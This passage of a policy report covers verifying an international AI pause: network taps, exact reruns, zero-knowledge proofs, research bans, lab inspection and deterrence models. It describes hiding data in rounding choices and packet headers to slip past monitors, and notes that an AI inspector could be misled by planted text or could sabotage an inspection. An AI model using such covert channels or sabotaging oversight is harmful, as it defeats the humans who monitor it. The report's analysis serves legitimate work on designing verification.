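The verifier can also compare total energy use, calculated from power readings, but not precisely. Kimpson and colleagues assume that even rerunning the work on the same model of chip would predict the energy only to within a few per cent, because firmware and cooling differ between the verifier's computers and the prover's site.

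### Messages hidden in honest traffic

A model can give slightly different results when it runs the same request twice, because chips round when they add numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Occasionally this changes the next word. A verifier who tolerates such differences gives the prover some freedom to choose words, and those choices can carry a secret message.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape the best available checks. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden channel would carry

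200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, with every chip fully occupied and the cheat in control of every answer. But it means that about 0.5 per cent of the output could carry something else, which is 50 times the maximum that Clymer set in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* for blocking reinforcement learning.

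The remedy is to make the rerun exact, which according to the overview requires recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the model was divided among the chips, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the prover can log it as a single number. Operators can also use software that always adds in the same order. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has done this in a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed.

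Senders can also hide messages in the way data travels. Every packet on a network has a header with some numbers the sender can choose freely, and the sender can vary the timing and order of packets. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to prevent this. It overwrites those numbers with random ones and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To stop either side from controlling the random numbers and misusing them, the prover and the verifier each commit to a number, reveal it, and combine the two.

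The prover could still fake hardware failures and signal by choosing when an answer breaks off. At normal failure rates for 200,000 chips, this would carry only about a thousand bits a day. The design does not limit secret messages coming into the data centre.

Where inspectors put the taps matters a lot for a pause. The gateway between the data centre and the outside world can stop a cheat from getting a new model out, but not from training one inside. A government could leave the finished weights in the chips' memory until it expelled the inspectors. Taps around smaller groups of chips and regular memory wipes would each make that harder. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge would add less than 0.01 per cent to the upfront cost of the data centre. Tapping the much faster connections inside it would be harder, and inspectors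 might have to sample the traffic instead of recording all of it.

### Whose computers do the rerunning

The computers that repeat the work handle the prover's weights and its customers' conversations. Shavit hoped to use a cluster that both governments trusted for this, but the overview recommends giving up that idea. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

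If the verifier supplies the computers, it can be sure what program they ran, but the prover then has to worry about what they secretly send back to the verifier. Shielding and jamming might limit secret transmissions to about 1,000 bits per second, which would protect weights much better than ideas. At that rate, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds, and a single sensitive prompt may take even less.

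If the prover supplies the computers, the verifier learns very little about the work, so it has little to leak. But the verifier can't trust what the computers report about the program they ran. It can only check what is visible from outside, such as the size of the inputs and outputs.

Cankaya would install at least three sets of computers in the same sealed space, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them would receive the same data, and no verdict could leave unless they all produced the same one. The prover's own equipment would retransmit the verdict to strip out any hidden signal, and the verifier would receive a copy to check that the prover had not altered it. The verifier could still use its computer to leak one bit, by having it give a wrong answer that blocks the verdict, so the two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to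 tolerate.

Ordinary AI chips could do the heavy arithmetic in this arrangement, even if nobody fully trusted them. A small, simple controller would send them the inputs but withhold the result the prover declared, so a tampered chip could not return a matching answer without doing the calculation.

The installation might fit in three racks. Putting one in every data centre would keep the data on site but create many places to guard. With a few shared installations, the prover would have to send its secrets elsewhere.

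### Compartmentalisation

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a way to rule out training without reading the prover's code. They argue that inference has a property that frontier training necessarily lacks, even if a cheating prover designs a training method to imitate it.

The operator first commits to a fixed set of weights and code. The workload is compartmentalised if all its traffic divides into pairs of inputs and outputs, each below a certain size, and the fixed program can reproduce every output from its own input with a limited amount of computation. Answering a question easily meets these conditions, because a prompt of a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes and the answer doesn't depend on what other customers asked.

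Training fails this check because each step depends on all the steps before it. To reproduce a late step from the original weights, the prover would have to repeat the entire run, which would exceed the limit on computation. If it instead included the partly trained model in the input, a trillion weights and everything needed to continue training them would take up at least 8 terabytes, four million times as much as the prompt.

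A cheating operator would try to shrink that difference, perhaps by training a small adapter instead of the whole model. But an adapter a hundredth the size of the model would occupy about 10 gigabytes, which is still 5,000 times too large. The operator could also ask to replace the fixed weights with a supposedly improved version, so the verifier would have to control how often they changed. The method seems well suited to a pause in which data centres run a short list of old models. It would suit a pause that allowed researchers to do some training less well, because their permitted work would fail the same test.

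Even with a perfect result, somebody could still use an approved model's answers to train another model on hidden chips. The overview suggests that AI systems inside the sealed computers could read the sampled work and judge its purpose. Such a system might notice thousands of attempts at the same programming task. But a cheater could plant text in the samples to mislead the system, and customers might object to having their conversations read for treaty inspections, even by an AI.

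### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might remove the need for shared computers. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the prover would show, without disclosing the model's weights, that a recorded output came from a model it had already committed to. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof.

zkLLM, a system for large language models, takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Processing the tokens takes about a third of a second at half the chip's peak speed, so the proof costs over 2,000 times as much as the work. The overview argues that sampling makes this affordable. At a site with 200,000 chips, 100 chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent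 of the requests were false. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips.

However, zkLLM proves a version of the calculation that uses whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. In experiments with tiny models, proving the chip's exact arithmetic took over a million times as long as the original calculation. Proving the whole-number version was about ten times faster, but the mismatch between the two versions left room to hide about 0.3 bits in each token.

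Researchers disagree about whether checking only a sample of tokens is enough when proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it. If a site used 0.1 per cent of its computing power for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. A cheat could then expect to pass off about a billion false tokens before being caught, and these could carry about 2 gigabytes of data. That seems tolerable, since it is less than a tenth of one compressed update for a trillion-weight model.

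Critics reply that a proof for one token has to cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation, so 10,000 earlier tokens would multiply the computation by another 10,000. The prover could avoid this by committing to the model's intermediate results at every step and proving only the step that the verifier picked. But each false step could then carry about 30 kilobytes of intermediate results instead of 2 bytes of text. A billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes, enough for about a thousand compressed updates. The case that sampling makes proofs practical is therefore stronger than the case that it limits what a cheat could send. The proofs also depend on the rules programmed into them being correct, and past mistakes in such rules have allowed people to prove false statements.

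Proving training is harder than proving inference, but it matters where a pause allows small or exempted runs. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) think a working demonstration could be ready in about 36 months. The trainer would commit to the data, the starting weights and the model's design, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step while taps recorded the traffic between servers. If challenged about a step, the trainer would repeat it on ordinary chips and prove only that the numbers matched the hashes.

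Peigné and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mainly because the chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order. Earlier estimates put the extra cost of proving training at about 500,000 times the cost of the training itself. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the lower figure leaves out the cost of making the proofs. Nobody has yet measured the complete system, and the design does not cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres.

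### What engineers have built

Many of the parts exist, though mostly for other purposes.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices at stock exchanges, telecoms companies and defence networks | A version tested against attack by a state |
| Traffic-cleaning gateway | A modified network switch that handles 100 gigabits per second, and a software simulation of the new design at 39 megabits per second | Hardware for the new design |
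| Exact rerunning | Software that reproduces the rounding of a 4-billion-weight model | A version fast enough for large models |
| Sealed checking computers | Simpler systems that analyse nuclear warheads and release only a yes or no | A version that can rerun AI work |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs of inference for models with up to 13 billion weights | Exact arithmetic at large scale, and full training runs |

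Nobody has yet connected these parts and let a hostile team attack the result. A government planning to cheat could rehearse in secret on a copy of the system and use only the methods that worked. But it would still have to defeat every safeguard each time it cheated, since a single failure could expose it.

Cankaya and colleagues think a first test with one AI server, one gateway and one checking server would be representative, and that a small team of engineers could build the gateway in a few months. In a discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggested checking inference first, and auditing models after they are trained until methods for checking training itself are ready. That order suits a pause because most declared chips would be running existing models, but any training the pause allowed would be supervised less well until then.

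## Watching people and research

A researcher with one eight-chip server could make a pause easier to break without exceeding its limit on training runs. Inspectors who reran the server's small, legal experiments would find nothing false. But if an experiment led to a better training method, anyone who learned of the method, including the owner of a hidden cluster, would need fewer chips to build a dangerous model.

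### Why a limit on computation may not be enough

Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. At half speed, 8 H100s need

10^21 ÷ (8 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

MIRI's draft treaty would not require the owner to register that server or get approval for the experiments. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

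Scher and colleagues especially worry about sudden jumps in algorithms, which would give governments less time to lower the limit than steady progress does. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability about sevenfold. Another discovery that large would let a legal training run just under 10^24 FLOP match one that takes about 7 × 10^24 today, which is more than they think DeepSeek-R1 took. They also fear that an approach other than deep learning, the current way of training large networks, might need so few chips that counting chips would achieve little.

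But engineers report that many ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, and Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. To find out whether an idea works, researchers often need a cluster big enough for inspectors to notice. A pause that kept researchers from using large clusters would therefore slow research even if the research stayed legal, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. The case for banning research is stronger for the decades-long halt that MIRI wants than for a pause of a year or two.

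### What MIRI would ban

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training outside monitored sites or getting around the compute limits;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips;
- better ways of manufacturing those chips.

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. Officials from the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted topics to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or help another country do so.

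The boundary would be hard to draw. A hospital team that learned to train a tumour-spotting model with a tenth of the usual data might have found a method that also works for language models. The draft requires each country to set up a secure way to report such accidental discoveries. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it.

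### How inspectors would check a research ban

Under the draft, a national agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers whose work came close to the banned topics, and would punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers, and a researcher's own government could send someone to attend. The officials would also track where the researchers worked, and place auditors in organisations whose legal work was hard to distinguish from banned research.

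Watching the people who could do AI research is manageable if only the most skilled matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Interviewing all 5,000 every three months would take about 80 interviews each working day. It would be much harder to watch the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or the many millions who have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI.

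Employment records could show that a well-known researcher had left a laboratory for an unexplained job, and which researchers needed work. A research ban would leave many AI researchers unemployed, and paying them to do something else might be as useful as watching them. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center for a similar purpose, to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

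Interviews help only if interviewers can tell when people are lying. Scher suggests sponsoring research into better lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse it. The CIA already requires its staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

Scher's catalogue of 28 possible verification methods includes one that depends less on honesty. Someone who discovered a better training method on a small hidden cluster would want to use it on a large one, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors could have software compare the code of every training run on those clusters with a list of known training methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. The check would not catch a cheat who had a large hidden cluster, and there would be little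 code to compare under a pause that allowed almost no training.

Scher guesses that a legal ban alone would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. That would greatly slow progress by private researchers, but the guess hardly applies to researchers whose own government has ordered them to work in secret.

A government that lists its AI researchers, reads their messages and decides what they may publish could easily use those powers for political repression. Scher acknowledges this risk. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built by a private company and controlled by perhaps one to ten people would be a greater threat to freedom. Even if they are right, a researcher in an authoritarian country would need some protection from the government hosting the inspectors.

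### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project would let research continue and make nearly all of it public. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo lists total research transparency as the second principle of Plan A, after buying time. Companies would publish their code, their experiments and the written reasoning of their AI systems, but the weights and some of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres. Outsiders could pay to run their own experiments there.

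Publication would help inspectors a great deal, because researchers at rival companies have the expertise to recognise a violation and a motive to report it. They could also look for problems that officials hadn't thought to ask about. Companies would have less reason to race for new methods, since their competitors would see each discovery immediately.

Openness would also help secret laboratories, which could read the published work. The planners very roughly guess that two-thirds of new algorithmic progress would reach secret projects under full transparency, compared with 14 per cent if researchers worked in sealed sites without outside communication. They accept this risk because they think badly informed regulation is more dangerous, and because legal projects would have far more chips than secret ones. If a pause stopped legal training, the extra chips would no longer offer that protection,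 and each published improvement would help secret projects catch up with legal models that were not advancing. Openness therefore suits the years of supervised development in Plan A better than a long pause.

### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would be let into each other's AI companies. This would show the research to the rival government without necessarily making it public. Inspectors could read the companies' code, messages and logs. They would see about as much as a company's own head of security but could not change anything.

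Choussat and Khoja say none of this requires new technology, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment to keep track of their computing. The companies would mainly have to give inspectors accounts on those systems. Inspectors could begin with the jobs that used the most chips and ask what each one was for.

Inspectors could also enforce rules that would be very hard to check from outside a laboratory. For example, governments might limit how long AI agents could work without supervision, how much computing a company could devote to its own use of AI, or which abilities post-training could improve. Inspectors would be especially useful under a pause that permitted some safety research, because an inspector who had read the plan and spoken to the team could often distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, which a power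 meter cannot do.

The most obvious drawback is the loss of trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined state can already steal them, since researchers describe breakthroughs in company chat channels and spies can bribe staff. RAND, an American research organisation, partly agrees. It says ideas are harder to protect than weights because they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, but it does not consider the problem intractable. Spies also steal only some of what they want, whereas inspectors could read nearly everything and pass it to a secret laboratory at home, which would then need fewer chips. A strict pause would limit this loss, since laboratories would produce few new methods, but the leading country would still lose much of its advantage.

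To find undeclared laboratories, Choussat and Khoja rely on counting chips. They expect the two governments to reach a confident count, which is optimistic given how uncertain the estimates of smuggling are. But inspectors inside a known laboratory could help, because they would notice if its best engineers stopped coming to work.

The amount of material is another difficulty, now that AI agents write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Suppose one laboratory runs 1,000 agents and each writes 50 tokens a second. Together they produce

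1,000 × 50 × 86,400 ≈ 4.3 billion tokens a day.

An inspector who read 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 160,000 tokens, so reading everything would take about 27,000 inspectors. Choussat and Khoja suggest having AI systems do the reading and pass anything suspicious to a person. These could be the company's own agents or outside systems that the inspectors trust. The outside systems seem the better choice, because the company could have trained its own agents to overlook violations. But Scher warns that even a trusted system might be tricked by the text it reads, or might try to sabotage the inspection.

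Reading a random sample of records would work for some violations, such as a large secret training run, because the run leaves thousands of records and inspectors need to find only one. But a sample would probably miss a new algorithm, which may take up a single page.

Whether either government would admit the inspectors is a political question. Choussat and Khoja expect both to want a deal if AI begins to cause mass unemployment or help terrorists, because each would suffer from the other's recklessness. They point out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades entering each other's military bases to count warheads. Inspecting AI laboratories would be harder, because inspectors who read a laboratory's code may learn how to build its systems, a risk that counting warheads did not carry. In September, Trump said he was not looking to open up American AI to China, which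 suggests that Washington was far from such a deal.

If a state refused, or later threw the inspectors out, Choussat and Khoja propose slowing its AI development with export controls, sabotage of its suppliers and cyberattacks on its training runs. These measures might deter a refusal, but they would not reveal what was happening inside the laboratory. A saboteur would also need to know where the training was taking place.

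### Reporting on your own government

Companies and regulators have long relied on whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money their information helps it collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee who reports a company can turn to the state for protection, but under a pause, the state itself might have ordered the violation. It could watch employees through cameras, tamper with their computers and arrest anyone who contacted a foreign inspector.

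Baker and colleagues suggest a way for staff to speak to inspectors without drawing attention to themselves. The inspectors would control a building near the laboratory, and the agreement would require the laboratory to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same length of time, so nobody would stand out by staying longer.

In the building, each employee would sit at a computer and read what the employer had declared about their work. A representative of each side would be in the room but unable to see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors would use a hash to confirm that these declarations matched the ones they had received elsewhere. The employee could say whether the declarations were true. An employee who had never heard of a secret project might still recognise that the account of their own work was false.

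To limit espionage, the two governments would agree in advance which questions inspectors could ask, and employees could not take out code, data or weights. Employees could tell their own government if an inspector pressed them for more. Inspectors would pay whistleblowers only after independently confirming what they reported, to discourage made-up reports. Whistleblowers could also receive asylum.

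A government might hide the employees who knew the most, or send impostors. Inspectors could compare employees' names with published papers and social media, and test whether people knew what their jobs required. Each impostor would also be another person who could reveal the deception.

MIRI's draft adds legal protection by cancelling any confidentiality contract that forbids such reports, making retaliation a violation of the treaty and offering asylum to whistleblowers' families. It does not include payment, partly because governments might see that as bribing their citizens to betray them. Asylum is of little use to somebody whose relatives cannot leave the country. Anonymity is also weak in a small team, because if inspectors asked to see a hidden site that only five people knew about, the government would have just five suspects.

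Even a truthful report might not lead to an inspection. Under the draft, the executive council must agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a suspected site, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking it would be suspicious, and the other government could act on its own intelligence, but inspectors would not have seen inside the building.

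### What people know and what chips show

People and equipment tend to provide different evidence. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about each type of violation, and the table compares what those staff would know with the physical evidence.

| Violation | What equipment might show | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret training on declared chips | Unexplained traffic, odd power use or a failed rerun | The engineers, the officials who ordered it and the data centre's staff |
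| A hidden data centre | Missing serial numbers, waste heat or heavy electricity use | Builders, suppliers, guards and accountants |
| A false declaration | A rerun that gives a different result | Employees whose real work does not match it |
| Research on a few chips | Very little | A handful of researchers |

Evidence from equipment is easier to test than an informant's memory, because inspectors from both sides can repeat a failed rerun. The accused government will also say that the informant is lying. But people can explain what a computing job was for and tell inspectors which building to visit. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could also begin almost at once, while many of the devices still need years of development.

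The two kinds of evidence strengthen each other, because a government would probably need specialists in attacking hardware to get around a network tap or a chip's security features. A researcher whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and said that the few groups that are very good at attacks know one another. Inspectors might be able to offer most of the leading researchers a private conversation.

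*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts cheap technical surveillance for everyone and a flood of disinformation, and says electronic messages may become less secure. AI could also make sources easier to catch, since counterintelligence services might use it to predict where foreign officers will meet them.

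The larger threat to this kind of evidence is that secret projects may need fewer people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a secret project that size independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that nobody did would be 0.99^287, or about 6 per cent. For a team of 20 helped by AI agents, it would be 82 per cent, and higher still if the government had chosen people for their loyalty.

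Baker and colleagues expect a project to keep needing managers, builders and maintenance staff even if AI does all the engineering. They also suggest training the AI to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation. Scher worries more about the point when AI can do most AI research, because a secret project may then need only chips, rather than both chips and experts.

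## Judging whether a warning would come in time

A pause can survive some cheating if the other side finds out early enough to respond. Suppose the US government learns that a secret Chinese laboratory is training a forbidden model. If the project needs another ten months to overtake the best American models, American companies can start training again and stay ahead. If the laboratory has already finished the model and copied its weights, nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, does not count detection this late as a warning.

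Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. They estimate a country's break-out time, which is how long it would need to build a weapon, and Harack and colleagues note that this affects how often they have to inspect. For a pause, the equivalent condition is

time to detect the cheating + time to respond < time the cheat needs to catch up.

A warning is early enough if it comes before the cheating side gains an advantage that the other side can no longer counter, even if it comes after the first violation. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed MIRI's limit within days, faster than any inspectorate could react, but with today's algorithms it would need 13 years to match a late-2026 frontier run.

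### A response window that shrinks

In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of how long that takes. The model has a leader and a follower, and it begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. The follower is at the level the leader reached six months earlier. Both then agree to pause, but the follower secretly continues.

The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research goes at a constant speed,

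catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Gan takes a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project. For a follower six months behind, that implies a u of about 3.9, so diffusion must supply about 80 per cent of its early progress.

The full model adds the growth of computing power. Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months, even during the pause, and that research capacity doubles every year. A follower who starts cheating later needs to make the same amount of progress but has more chips, so the response window shrinks while both sides are complying. In this model the window opens when the cheating starts, so it has to allow time for both detection and response.

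| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

An inspectorate that could always detect cheating within ten months would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later.

### When deterrence costs too much

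The last column of the table comes from a simple game. Each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A government that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2. If its rival finds out in time, the rival resumes training and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of an open race. With a chance p of being caught in time, cheating stops being worthwhile when

3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5, or p ≥ 32 per cent.

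Neither government will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys at most 0.056 findings per month. At this rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32 per cent chance of discovering a secret project, so that is the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below that window 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring this would take.

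The next table shows the last month in which the agreement holds under other assumptions.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate response | Response takes one month | Response takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gan's baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

The 31.8 in the first row is the end of the model's range. Gan's pause is meant to last 36 months, and a follower who started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the pause ended.

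These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values the game assigns to survival and strategic control, and the other inputs come from an illustrative scenario. Changing any of these inputs can move the dates a lot. In the scenario, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to resume training would not deter anyone. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more credible, but if governments believed the 80 per cent figure, the agreement would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

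The 32 per cent standard is also lenient. At the start of the pause, it would mean waiting an average of 31 months for a finding, and a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is about three and a half times the most that either side would accept. The standard works only if the rival weighs its payoffs as the model assumes, and intelligence analysts may not be willing to assume that.

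In another respect, the model may be too pessimistic, because it treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can exploit it before the leader moves ahead again.

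The window shrinks as chips accumulate, and this result depends least on the chosen numbers. The window also starts shorter when the rivals are more alike. If the follower has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such rivals could not begin a pause at the baseline cost, but they could at half that cost. If they are also equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead, and the outcome depends on how big a lead has to be to matter. China has far fewer chips than the United States, so by this reasoning a pause would be easier to sustain now than after China caught up.

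### Falling thresholds

Gan's timeline accounts only for chips, and better algorithms would shorten it. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the lower rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a late-2026 frontier model in about seven years. At the higher rate, it would take less than two years. If a pause slowed gains in algorithmic efficiency to 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes, it would take about 19 years.

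To keep the same capabilities out of reach, negotiators would have to repeatedly lower the limit. With threefold gains each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. If the registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents fell in proportion, the owner of a single H100 would have to register it. Inspectors would be looking for clusters far too small to detect from satellite images or electricity use. In the extreme case, according to *The Closing Window*, somebody could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card, and controlling chips would probably no longer work.

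Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### Chips that pile up

If the stock of chips doubled every six months, it would be 64 times as large after three years. A training run that took five months at the start could then take a little over two days, if developers could spread the work across the larger stock. Tom Davidson warned about this kind of buildup. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides would have much less time to notice that anything was going wrong.

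The collapse of a deal may be a bigger risk than secret cheating. Two of Plan A's authors give personal estimates of these risks. One puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent. The other puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, or threatens to, at around 20 per cent.

Plan A proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would put the data centres it builds after the deal in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. If the deal failed, neither country could defend its chips, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance. This avoids a fight over the data centres only if the demolition works, and it requires each government to put some of its most valuable property beside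 its main rival.

A limit on the number of chips would be simpler. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so freezing that capacity would keep the window from shrinking. Even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. The hardwired pause that Eichengreen and colleagues propose would go further, since the stock of chips that can train models would fall each year.

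Limiting chips has two drawbacks. Companies could not expand the services that a pause is supposed to leave alone, at least until inference-only chips were available. A hidden stock of chips would also matter more if the legal stock were smaller. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips could be the most powerful in the world if governments had dismantled the rest. For a pause of a year or two, growth in the legal stock seems the greater danger, because it affects both sides at once and happens without anyone breaking a rule.

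### Fifteen ways to lose the option

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, describes 15 developments, including some in chips and algorithms, that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It also rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Developments | Rated almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked old chips, untracked new chips, defeated monitoring | None |
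| Falling thresholds | Distributed training, better algorithms, new approaches and longer inference, failed research restrictions | Better algorithms, new approaches and longer inference |
| Dangerous models | Their development, their release, the release of models that can run and copy themselves without people | All three |
| Politics | Dependence on AI, company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement, geopolitical change | None |

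A finished model that could cause a catastrophe would be the most serious problem for a pause, because inspectors would have to control inference as well as training. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, so inspectors would have to watch even small clusters that a pause would normally ignore. Deleting the model would not reassure anyone, because there is no known way to prove that every copy is gone. Training leaves copies on many machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte.

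Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a dangerous one. AI agents already write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so some existing models may be close to meeting this criterion. If so, a pause that let people run them freely would allow some of the AI development it was meant to stop.

*The Closing Window* admits that nobody can identify the point of no return for any of these developments, and concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, that argument could justify almost any restriction at any time. It is more persuasive for the measures Barnett recommends, which would be useful under many policies and would not halt development. Under these proposals, governments would track existing chips and require location checks that owners can't switch off. They would also steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of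 owning it, and keep chip-making machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections later.

### Buying more time

The agreement itself could tighten the detection standard every few months as the window shrinks, or set an earlier end date for the pause. It could also commit both sides to equal amounts of safety research, verified by inspectors. In Gan's example, the research commitment makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both sides, so cheating becomes less tempting and governments will pay more for monitoring. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. It would still last longer than it would without the commitment even if the extra inspections raised the cost of monitoring by up to 27 per cent.

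Better security at the leading laboratories would help as well, because the follower relies heavily on knowledge that spreads from them. If half as much spread, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up at the start instead of 12. Whole-lab inspection and Plan A's open research could both make this spread harder to limit.

### How much doubt is acceptable

Even with a perfect estimate of the window, someone would still have to decide how likely a warning must be. The nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 show that science can do little to settle that question.

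Monitoring stations could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but they could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. That left the question of how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the usual American figure as 20 visits a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory.

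That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If ten of them had been secret tests and inspectors had chosen which tremors to visit at random, 20 visits would have given them a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site. Seven visits would have given them a 53 per cent chance, and three visits a 27 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but seismologists could not have determined which of these chances was good enough.

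The number of inspections each side would accept changed with the politics. According to Time's chronology of the talks, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960 and none in November 1961. By early 1963 it was again willing to accept two or three, while the Americans had come down to seven. President John F. Kennedy was privately prepared to consider six or even five. In April he and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the remaining difference "should not be impossible to resolve", and suggested a quota spread over several years. Their letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), also shows that the two sides disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number before the procedures, whereas the West would not agree on a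 number without knowing what inspectors would be allowed to do. Khrushchev withdrew his offer at a meeting in July, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

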